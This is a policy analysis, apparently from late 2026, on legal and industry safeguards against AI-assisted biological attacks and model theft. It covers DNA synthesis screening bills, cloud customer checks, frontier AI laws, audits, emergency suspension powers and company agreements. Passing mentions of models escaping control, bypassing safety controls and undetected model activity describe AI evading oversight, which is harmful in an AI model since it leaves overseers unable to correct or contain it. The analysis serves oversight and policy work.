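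The letter calls the evidence on present-day biological risk from AI "genuinely mixed" and bases its case for screening on concerns that predate chatbots. That is sensible, given how little the trial with 153 novices could establish. Suppliers should check who is buying part of a dangerous virus even if nobody knows exactly how much uplift a model provides.

The signatories applauded the legislative efforts under way. The most direct is the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced in January as S. 3741. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States. The companies would have to screen orders and customers, and auditors would test them at random intervals. A company that broke the rules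 could owe up to $750,000, and an individual up to $500,000.

The bill as introduced has two important omissions. It does not explicitly require suppliers to keep records of orders, which was half of what the letter asked for. It also envisages a shared system for detecting a dangerous order split among several suppliers, but *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening*, a review of the bill, argues that the wording permits such a system without requiring anyone to build it. Congress could fix both with short amendments.

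OpenAI had backed the Cotton–Klobuchar bill by June, according to a newsletter from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB, 2026). In September it also endorsed the SCALE Biology Act, the Web of Biological Data Act and the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act (The Straits Times, *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*). The SCALE Biology Act would set up a NIST research programme on measurement standards. Better measurements might eventually improve screening, but the bill wouldn't require any supplier to screen.

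The House has passed one bill on the subject, H.R. 3029. The House Science Committee's summary, *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, describes the bill as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". The bill would support voluntary standards and, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50, authorise $5 million a year for NIST. Another House bill, *H.R. 10197* (2026), deals with the security of DNA synthesis and is still in committee, according to the tracker PolicySoup.

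| Bill | Would it make screening compulsory? | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| S. 3741 (Cotton–Klobuchar) | Yes | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in January 2026 |
| H.R. 10197 | NTI treats it as a basis for compulsory screening | Sent to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in August 2026 |
| H.R. 3029 | No | Passed by the House and sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in July 2026 |
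| SCALE Biology Act (H.R. 8981) | No | Introduced in the House in May 2026 |
| Web of Biological Data Act and AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act | Their titles concern data rather than screening | Before Congress when OpenAI endorsed them in September 2026 |

Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. In November, NTI was already urging the sponsors of S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 to combine the two bills and aim for enactment early in the next Congress.

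### Rules in the UK and the European Union

The UK government's screening guidance, published in October 2024, asks suppliers to check customers and orders, and asks buyers to choose suppliers that do so. It covers privately funded buyers, whom the US policy leaves out, but neither suppliers nor buyers have a legal duty to follow it.

The European Commission proposed a stronger approach in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. The proposal would put legal duties on companies that sell synthetic DNA of concern or synthesis machines, regardless of who funds the buyer. In that respect it resembles the Cotton–Klobuchar bill more than the White House policy. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve the proposal before it can become law.

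A supplier in one of these places can sell to customers in the others, so the weakest rules matter most to an attacker. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that the United States could spread screening without a treaty by making it a condition of selling to American customers.

### Objections to mandatory screening

Opponents of compulsory screening argue that deciding which sequences are dangerous is subjective and that compliance could burden smaller companies, according to Quartz. The first point is true of borderline sequences, so suppliers need specialists as well as lists, but it isn't a good reason to leave clear cases unchecked.

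The cost to small companies is a more serious problem because much of it doesn't depend on how much they sell. If software flags 1% of orders and a specialist spends half an hour on each flagged order, a supplier with 100,000 orders a year needs 500 hours of a specialist's time. One with 1,000 orders needs only five hours, but it still has to buy the software, train someone to use it, store the records securely and pass the audits. Small suppliers could share these costs by paying an outside company to screen for them, and Hopkins recommends expanding that industry. Free tools also help, and Alexanian spent several years building an open-source one before she joined Sentinel Bio.

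Small laboratories face delays as well as higher prices. S. 3741 would let suppliers offer faster reviews to institutions with a record of legitimate work, such as accredited universities. A new company or an independent scientist would wait longer, much as newcomers struggle to qualify for restricted AI models. The bill would reduce the burden by exempting clearly harmless products from customer checks. Delaying the remaining orders by a few days seems reasonable when the alternative is to let anyone buy part of a pandemic virus unchecked.

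#### Desktop machines

A laboratory that owns a benchtop synthesiser can make its own DNA. The manufacturer can check the buyer at the time of sale but may know nothing about what the laboratory makes afterwards. The November policy bars federally funded laboratories from buying synthesisers that run jobs without authorisation from a verified screening system, with limited exceptions for offline use.

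This is the right kind of control because it still applies after the machine is sold, but it doesn't cover private buyers and presumably can't add a lock to older machines already in use. Sentinel Bio considers secure machines necessary for its 2030 goals, yet Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works on the problem full-time.

#### Foreign suppliers

S. 3741 would cover a foreign company that sells DNA to someone in the United States, but it would be difficult to enforce if the company had no American assets. Inspecting parcels is a poor substitute. US border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*.

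Hopkins' market-access argument is persuasive for large foreign suppliers, which want American customers. It doesn't apply to a supplier that sells only elsewhere, and an attacker could have the DNA delivered outside the United States. The bill also wouldn't cover an American company's sales to foreign customers, though NTI wants Congress to include them.

National rules leave a gap because an attacker can look for a supplier abroad, but they still make an attack harder. Finding an obscure foreign supplier takes more time and contacts, and gives the attacker more chances to make a mistake that someone notices.

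#### Whether AI companies are shifting the burden

The AI executives who signed the June letter asked Congress to regulate DNA companies, which would have to pay for software, specialists and audits. The letter proposes no new duties for AI developers, although Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, observed that their technology had helped create the threat.

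Two DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, endorsed S. 3741, according to the Office of Senator Cotton. They have a commercial interest in the bill, because companies that already screen would no longer lose orders to rivals that don't. That interest is a reason to watch how the rules treat small competitors, but it doesn't weaken the case for having rules.

Some AI companies have also accepted demands on themselves. OpenAI, for example, supports a proposal to place independent evaluators inside leading developers (see the section on legal duties). The charge that developers are shifting the burden would be much stronger if they cited DNA screening as a reason to weaken their own safeguards. Wormuth, who heads NTI and signed the letter, calls screening critical but says it should not be the only guardrail.

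The two kinds of safeguard also fail in different cases. Screening against a list of known sequences is least reliable for new designs like those in Anthropic's toxin case, where the developer could see more of the work than a DNA supplier could. A developer cannot see what people do with an open-weight model, but a DNA supplier still receives the order. AI companies that want to answer the criticism could help pay for free screening software and for testing it regularly against their newest models.

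### What cloud providers can check

Suppliers of computing power could also screen their customers. Some of the same companies would have to do this, since Microsoft and Google both rent out chips. These checks matter for cyberattacks as well as biology. Someone who wants to train, alter or run a model outside its developer's monitoring needs suitable chips, and renting them is often easier than buying them.

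*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud companies verify customers whose use of computing power exceeds a threshold and report high-risk ones to the government. The threshold would exempt most ordinary customers from these checks.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The reporting requirement lost its legal basis when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, before Commerce had finalized the rule. The identity requirement was based on a 2021 order, which the revocation left in place.

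In May 2025, the US Commerce Department took a narrower approach, warning cloud providers that they might need an export licence if they knew that a customer from certain countries, including China, would use their chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Because this duty depends on what providers know, it is weak unless they must also ask customers how they will use the chips.

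Even a cloud provider that questions its customers learns a limited amount. It can see who pays, where they connect from, how many chips they rent and for how long, and how much data moves in and out. It generally can't see what a customer's program is doing, because contracts and encryption protect the customer's code and data, and hospitals and banks would not rent the machines without that protection.

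That is enough to detect someone training a leading model, which takes tens of thousands of chips for weeks. But the small group in the first section doesn't need to train one. It could download an open-weight model and run it on a single server with eight chips, and to the provider it would look like any small business. A threshold low enough to include the group would also include a vast number of innocent customers, and the provider would have almost no way to tell them apart.

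Identity checks at that level would still give investigators a name to follow after an attack and make it harder for a banned customer to return. They would do much less to prevent an attack, because an order for eight chips reveals almost nothing about the buyer's intentions, while an order for part of a dangerous virus is a warning sign.

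## Legal duties, audits and incident reports

A developer can drop a voluntary safeguard when it becomes expensive, but a legal duty is harder to drop if an authority can detect and punish breaches. Legislators have so far concentrated on the largest models, and mostly require their developers to write and publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

### The rules so far

| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
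|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
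| Main duties | Test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, register with the state |
| Incident deadline | "Without undue delay" in the Act, 2 to 15 days in the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
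| Outside audit | The code calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Training operations are the calculations used to train a model, and their number is a rough guide to the model's abilities. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American ones, so it covers more models. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is just as capable as those above it. This flexibility is valuable because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. In a few years, a developer could match the abilities of a model at today's American threshold with far fewer operations, and neither state law would cover the new model unless legislators updated the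 figure.

The penalties differ even more. For a company with a worldwide annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California.

The AI Act states its duties for these models briefly, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the detail. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer reports on a model's risks to the Commission's AI Office when it puts the model on the market. The developer also sets a security goal that covers outside criminals and dishonest employees, a goal close to RAND's SL3. Most leading Western developers signed the code in 2025, though Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

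California passed two more laws on outside checks in 2026. SB 813 began as a plan for state-recognised private organisations to verify developers' safety practices, and AB 1405 as a plan to register AI auditors and regulate their conduct. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in the spring to increase transparency and accountability in the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

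### When someone steals the weights

Suppose a developer discovers on a Monday morning that an intruder has copied the weights of its best model. The model is large enough that every regime covers it, and nobody has been hurt. The table adds a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to the three sets of rules above.

| Regime | Whom the developer must tell, and when | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|
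| EU | The AI Office, by Saturday if the developer has signed the code | Demand documents, test the model, require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, and fine it |
| California | Probably nobody, unless the theft leads to death or injury | The attorney general can sue for a penalty |
| New York | Probably nobody, for the same reason | The attorney general can sue for a penalty |
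| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The Commerce Department, by Thursday | Sue for a penalty, and suspend or restrict the model if the danger is imminent and catastrophic |

California's SB 53 counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". New York's amended law follows California's closely, so it probably also excludes thefts that injure nobody. By the time somebody is hurt, the stolen weights may have been passed on several times. California's attorney general could still penalise a developer that had not protected the weights as its published framework promised, but might never hear about the theft.

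The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closes this gap by making unauthorised access to the weights reportable even if it caused no harm. California could close the gap in its own law by deleting a few words. The Act's 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so a company can't postpone its report by taking a month to reach a formal conclusion.

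In the EU, the requirement to report stolen model weights depends on the code of practice, which gives signatories five days to do so. The AI Act itself defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, so a company that hasn't signed the code could argue that a theft isn't a serious incident if it has caused no harm.

Each of these deadlines starts only when the developer notices the incident. OpenAI took 11 days to detect its models' activity in July 2026, so even a 72-hour rule would have let the report reach the government two weeks after the activity began. A report would still help the authorities trace the copy, warn other developers about the flaw the intruder used, and ask DNA suppliers to be more careful.

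The authorities' powers are also directed at the developer. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the company, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them, but not the thief. Suspending the developer's service would make sense if the intruder was still inside its network, but it wouldn't stop a copy running elsewhere.

### What an audit can establish

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed audit provisions of the texts compared here. It separates the question of whether a developer followed its own safety framework from the question of whether that framework and the developer's other practices are good enough.

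For a "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, an annual audit would address the first question. For a "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, a licensed external evaluator would also have to answer the second question and report at least every six months.

An auditor can usually determine whether a company did what it promised. Testing the filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms would have shown that they were missing, which reading the policy alone would not have revealed. If a developer runs its model on 20 platforms and the filters are off on one, an auditor who tests five at random has a one in four chance of finding the problem. An auditor who tests all 20 will find it if the company's list of platforms is complete.

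Judging whether safeguards are good enough is much harder. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Estimates of the risk alone can differ enormously, as the earlier example showed, and an evaluator would also have to estimate the benefits. One honest evaluator could therefore pass a model that another would fail. Evaluators are more likely to agree about specific weaknesses, such as an alert that nobody acted on, and those findings will probably be more useful than the overall verdict.

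Both kinds of audit require access to staff, systems and unedited records. The bill grants this access but lets developers impose security rules. In the annual audit, developers can ban note-taking and require auditors to read documents on the premises. These rules are reasonable because every auditor with access is another person an attacker could bribe. An auditor rarely needs to copy the weights and could use the same restricted software as the developer's staff.

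Limits on what an auditor may examine are more worrying. OpenAI, for example, set a one-week limit for the outside analysis of the Hugging Face incident. The FRONTIER Act would not forbid all such limits, but it would require evaluators of very large developers to describe any material limit in their reports. They would send those reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes first.

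### Who pays the auditor

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would choose and pay its own auditor. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and payment for an annual compliance audit could not depend on the result. These rules would prevent the crudest kind of corruption, but a developer could still switch to a more lenient auditor the following year.

That threat is serious in a small market. If five companies needed a licensed evaluator and one firm worked for all five, losing a client could cost the firm a fifth of its income.

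The best evidence on this problem comes from a pollution-audit experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had their readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

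A smokestack is much easier to measure than a safety framework, so the size of the effect may differ for AI audits, but the same method could be used. The FRONTIER Act would already charge developers fees to cover the cost of registering them, and Congress could add a fee to pay for evaluators assigned by the Commerce Department. Checking a sample of audits would be harder because a second team would need the same access, though the bill would let the department order a further assessment to test the first one's findings.

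The bill relies instead on licensing. An evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the bill would also shield evaluators from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Some protection may be necessary, since few firms could insure themselves against an epidemic, but protection this broad removes one of the main reasons for evaluators to be careful.

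### Enforcement so far

Authorities have barely begun to enforce these rules, and no fine appears to have been made public. The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and has started by sending binding requests for information, which do not mean that it has found a breach. A developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined for that alone.

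California's law has been in force for less than a year, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Consumer law does not specify how well a company must guard against biological weapons, but the FTC could use it against a company that misled the public about its safeguards.

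### The federal position in December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. President Trump's main measure on testing is Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that Trump had postponed a broader version in May, reportedly after calls from technology leaders.

The order set up a voluntary process. Federal agencies had until 1 August to devise a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. A developer can ask the government to assess its model, and can give agencies access to a covered one for 30 days before wider release. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that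 the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. An official later said the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

Thirty days is enough to run a cyber test and warn the operators of vulnerable systems. But the order's benchmark doesn't cover biological weapons, and a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, notes that the government will share results only "as appropriate" and that developers can do little to contest a designation based on classified evidence. A company might therefore learn that its model is dangerous but not which ability to restrict.

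Separate voluntary agreements with a testing centre in the Commerce Department do cover biological and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The smallest developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier would spend over $3 billion a year on AI, more than 300 times the centre's budget. The centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House.

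#### The FRONTIER Act's emergency power

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and will lapse with the current Congress in early January.

Its most far-reaching provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model does so by providing weapons help that isn't publicly available, acting without human oversight, or escaping control.

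1. The Secretary issues a provisional order. The developer first gets a chance to respond and correct the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest.
3. The Secretary can replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, and can renew that order only after making a new finding based on current facts.
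4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill does not define how probable a harm must be to count as "material". In the invented example, the model added about a 1 in 1,250 chance each year of an attack that would kill 10,000 people. That death toll is far above the limit of 50, but a Secretary and a developer could reasonably disagree about whether the risk is material, let alone imminent. The law would be easier to apply if Congress specified a probability or gave a few worked examples.

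#### Anthropic's draft and its rivals

Anthropic has privately shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes many of the same duties: testing, published safety plans, incident reports and regular reviews by registered evaluators. The draft also uses the same limits of 50 people and $1 billion.

The power to stop a model is narrower. The Commerce Department is the only federal agency that could suspend one, and it would have to persuade a federal judge first. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. That list should also include chemical weapons, because an attack could easily exceed the bill's threshold of 50, even if it would usually kill fewer people than an epidemic.

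Other members of Congress have proposed quite different approaches.

| Proposal | Main idea | Likely value against catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | A federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems | Would give the government its own evidence about dangerous abilities |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to shut their systems down, and Homeland Security could order it after certain catastrophic incidents | Works for hosted models but can't reach downloaded or stolen copies |
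| Senator Warner's SAFE AI Act | Testing led by NIST, and a ban on software meant to bypass AI safety controls | Could deter sellers of such software, though less so abroad |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A pause in advanced development until a new federal agency exists | Would delay new dangerous abilities, but not misuse of existing models |

*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes the first of these, and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the others.

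#### The votes

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to vote with every Democrat to pass one.

A presidential veto would be much harder to overcome. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Even with every Democrat in favour, supporters would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Solender reports that Trump has dismissed the urgency of federal AI rules, and the White House has preferred a voluntary accord with six companies (see the section on agreements between companies).

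Wiblin, a podcast host who wants AI development to slow down, thinks Congress could still attach measures to bills that a president finds hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill, and question company staff under oath. He also thinks mandatory incident reporting might attract the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Mandatory reporting seems more likely to win that support than an emergency power, because it costs companies little and leaves decisions about further action for later.

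### Should federal law override state law?

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the Act's targets.

Technology companies want one national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that states may define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most. His association estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on the association's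 assumption that AI would be adopted faster. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of what a few rules for the largest developers cost.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, replies that states acted because Congress didn't. He accepts that catastrophic risks are a matter for the federal government but opposes a broad override of state laws. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) quotes him on a proposed three-year freeze on state rules: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." His own bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

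The case for a federal rule on catastrophic misuse is strong. An epidemic can cross state borders, and a company dealing with a theft should not have to send different reports to several states. But under the original bill, states could lose their powers months before the federal duties began. The override has no delay, while developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and the Commerce Department would have up to 180 days to set up a way to report incidents. Congress should delay the override until the federal system works.

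On 19 November, Trahan announced a different solution, a revised bill that would set a minimum and let more protective state laws stand. Companies would then have to follow the strictest state's law, which is much of what they hoped to avoid. Someone would also have to decide which laws are more protective, which could be hard if a state law had a shorter deadline but a narrower definition of an incident. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes when Lau and colleagues wrote, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

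The administration has also tried to weaken state laws without new legislation. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that the president has no authority to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

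### Who should be able to stop a model?

Supporters of an emergency power can cite the warnings that OpenAI failed to act on before the Hugging Face attack. A developer that misjudges a danger is unlikely to stop in time, and a government that can only impose fines cannot act until the damage is done.

Opponents fear that an administration would use the power against a company it disliked. The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic makes that fear credible. The Commerce Department also imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, and members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis. The department withdrew the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

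The June episode is also an argument for a statute, because the government restricted models without one. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only lawful way to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. It would require written reasons, time limits and notice to Congress. An administration could still try to avoid the procedure by giving a different reason, such as trade policy.

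The bill is weakest in the first 45 days, when a court could hear only constitutional objections. Anthropic's draft has the opposite weakness, because the government would have to convince a judge before it could act. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, but few could assess a claim about a new model's biological abilities that quickly. A better rule would let the Secretary act at once and make the order expire after a week or two unless a judge extended it. The Commerce Department would also need a much stronger testing centre, or neither the Secretary nor the judge would have reliable evidence.

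### The burden on small firms

The thresholds exclude almost all small companies, because few can afford to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Schruers' argument about small businesses is therefore much stronger against state rules on chatbots or privacy than against these laws.

The FRONTIER Act counts both the original training and later changes when it measures a model's size. This leaves unclear whether a start-up that downloaded a very large open-weight model and adjusted it slightly would have to publish a report and disclose incidents as if it had trained the whole model. Congress could clarify this by counting only the computing operations a company performed itself, with an exception for changes that make a model more dangerous.

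The thresholds may also exempt some rich companies from too many duties. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion but sold nothing would not count as a "large" developer under the FRONTIER Act, because the definition requires both high spending and revenue above $50 million. The laboratory would have to report incidents but would not need a safety framework or an audit. Anthropic's proposal is better on this point because a developer of very large models can qualify through either revenue or research spending.

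The bill lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, which prevents a regulator from gradually extending the rules to small firms. But if better methods let a developer build a dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, only Congress could lower the thresholds to cover it.

### Rules drafted by the companies they bind

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that act as a "moat" against competitors. Anthropic can pay for evaluators and lawyers that a new rival might struggle to afford. Requiring a court order would also protect Anthropic from the kind of order it faced in June.

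Developers know things that legislators need to know, such as which tests are feasible and how long they take. Anthropic's draft would also impose real costs on Anthropic. Its limits of 50 people and $1 billion match those in California's law, so they are weak evidence that the company wrote the rules to suit itself. Legislators should look hardest at where the draft departs from existing law in the company's favour, particularly the bar on action by other agencies and the omission of chemical weapons.

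Publishing the draft would make that scrutiny easier, because scientists, smaller developers and state officials could propose changes before a member of Congress adopted the text. Companies can also influence the rules by persuading a president to delay or weaken them, which leaves no draft to examine.

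## Agreements between companies

Until a law requires the same safeguards of every developer, each must decide whether to hold back a dangerous model when its rivals might release theirs. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

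### Why each company gains by releasing first

Suppose companies A and B have each built a model that could help people make biological weapons. Each can release its model now or wait until its safeguards pass a demanding test. The table shows the value of each outcome in invented points, which include sales and the damage a catastrophe would do to the company itself.

| | B holds back | B releases now |
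|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| A releases now | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Both companies would rather hold back together than release together. But releasing earns A two more points whatever B does. A gets 8 instead of 6 if B holds back, and 3 instead of 1 if B releases. B faces the same choice, so both release and get 3 each.

A penalty changes the choice if its size multiplied by the chance of detection is more than two points. The penalty has to exceed four points if an outside evaluator catches half of all premature releases, and 20 points if the evaluator catches one in ten. Checking matters because outsiders can see that a model is on sale but not whether its safeguards passed the test.

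Companies can also punish each other, because every new model starts another round of the same choice. Suppose each holds back only as long as the other does, and after one breach neither ever holds back again. If the rival discovers a breach before the next round, the company that broke the promise gains two points once and then loses three in every later round. Breaking the promise leaves it worse off on average if the chance of another round is always above 40%. If the rival takes one round longer to notice, that chance has to be above 63%. Faster checking therefore makes a promise easier to keep even if nobody can impose a fine.

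The points leave out the harm to everyone outside the two companies. A company would suffer only a tiny part of the harm from an epidemic, so an agreement that suited both companies could still be too lax for the public. But real companies sometimes hold back alone, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Fear of lawsuits, concern for reputation and conviction can make waiting more attractive than it is in the table.

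### From Seoul to embedded evaluators

In 2023, seven companies voluntarily promised the Biden White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities and share information about risks and about attempts to get around safeguards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*.

Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made further commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish how they would measure the risks of their models, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks (ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*).

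Many signatories seem to have kept the promise to publish a safety framework, though not always on time. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, although some of the 12 may not have signed in Seoul. xAI issued a draft in February 2025, when the frameworks were due, and a finished version in August.

The second promise is much harder to check, because each company decides for itself when a risk is "sufficiently" reduced. Even the duty to be open about testing led to a dispute. TIME reported in August 2025 that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing details of its safety tests at the same time. Google said it had met its commitments.

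Companies give up less by sharing information about threats than by delaying a product. The Frontier Model Forum, which large US technology companies formed in 2023, announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If Anthropic warned the other members about a banned reseller, for example, they could look for the same reseller among their own customers. The warning would not stop the reseller from using a developer outside the group or one that ignored the warning.

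In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed embedded external evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedding external evaluators. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

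An embedded evaluator works inside the company over a long period, whereas most outside testers see a model briefly before its release. An embedded evaluator could have followed OpenAI's response to the alert in June 2026, which the later outside analysis did not cover. In the payoff table, embedding raises the chance of detection. It adds a penalty only if evaluators can tell the public or a regulator what they find. Rivals can also respond to a breach only if they hear about it, so the terms on which evaluators may speak matter as much as their access.

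### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). The document is one page long and contains four commitments:

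- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that prevent it from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives both sets of reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

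The Accord neither creates a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. According to PYMNTS, it also carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish audit results. The auditor assesses only whether controls are "operating as intended", so a weak filter that worked as designed could pass.

The agreement also leaves out some companies, and an attacker needs only one poorly guarded model. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing, although both companies had signed in Seoul. Even if each of the six signatories had an independent 90% chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all six would keep it would be only 53%.

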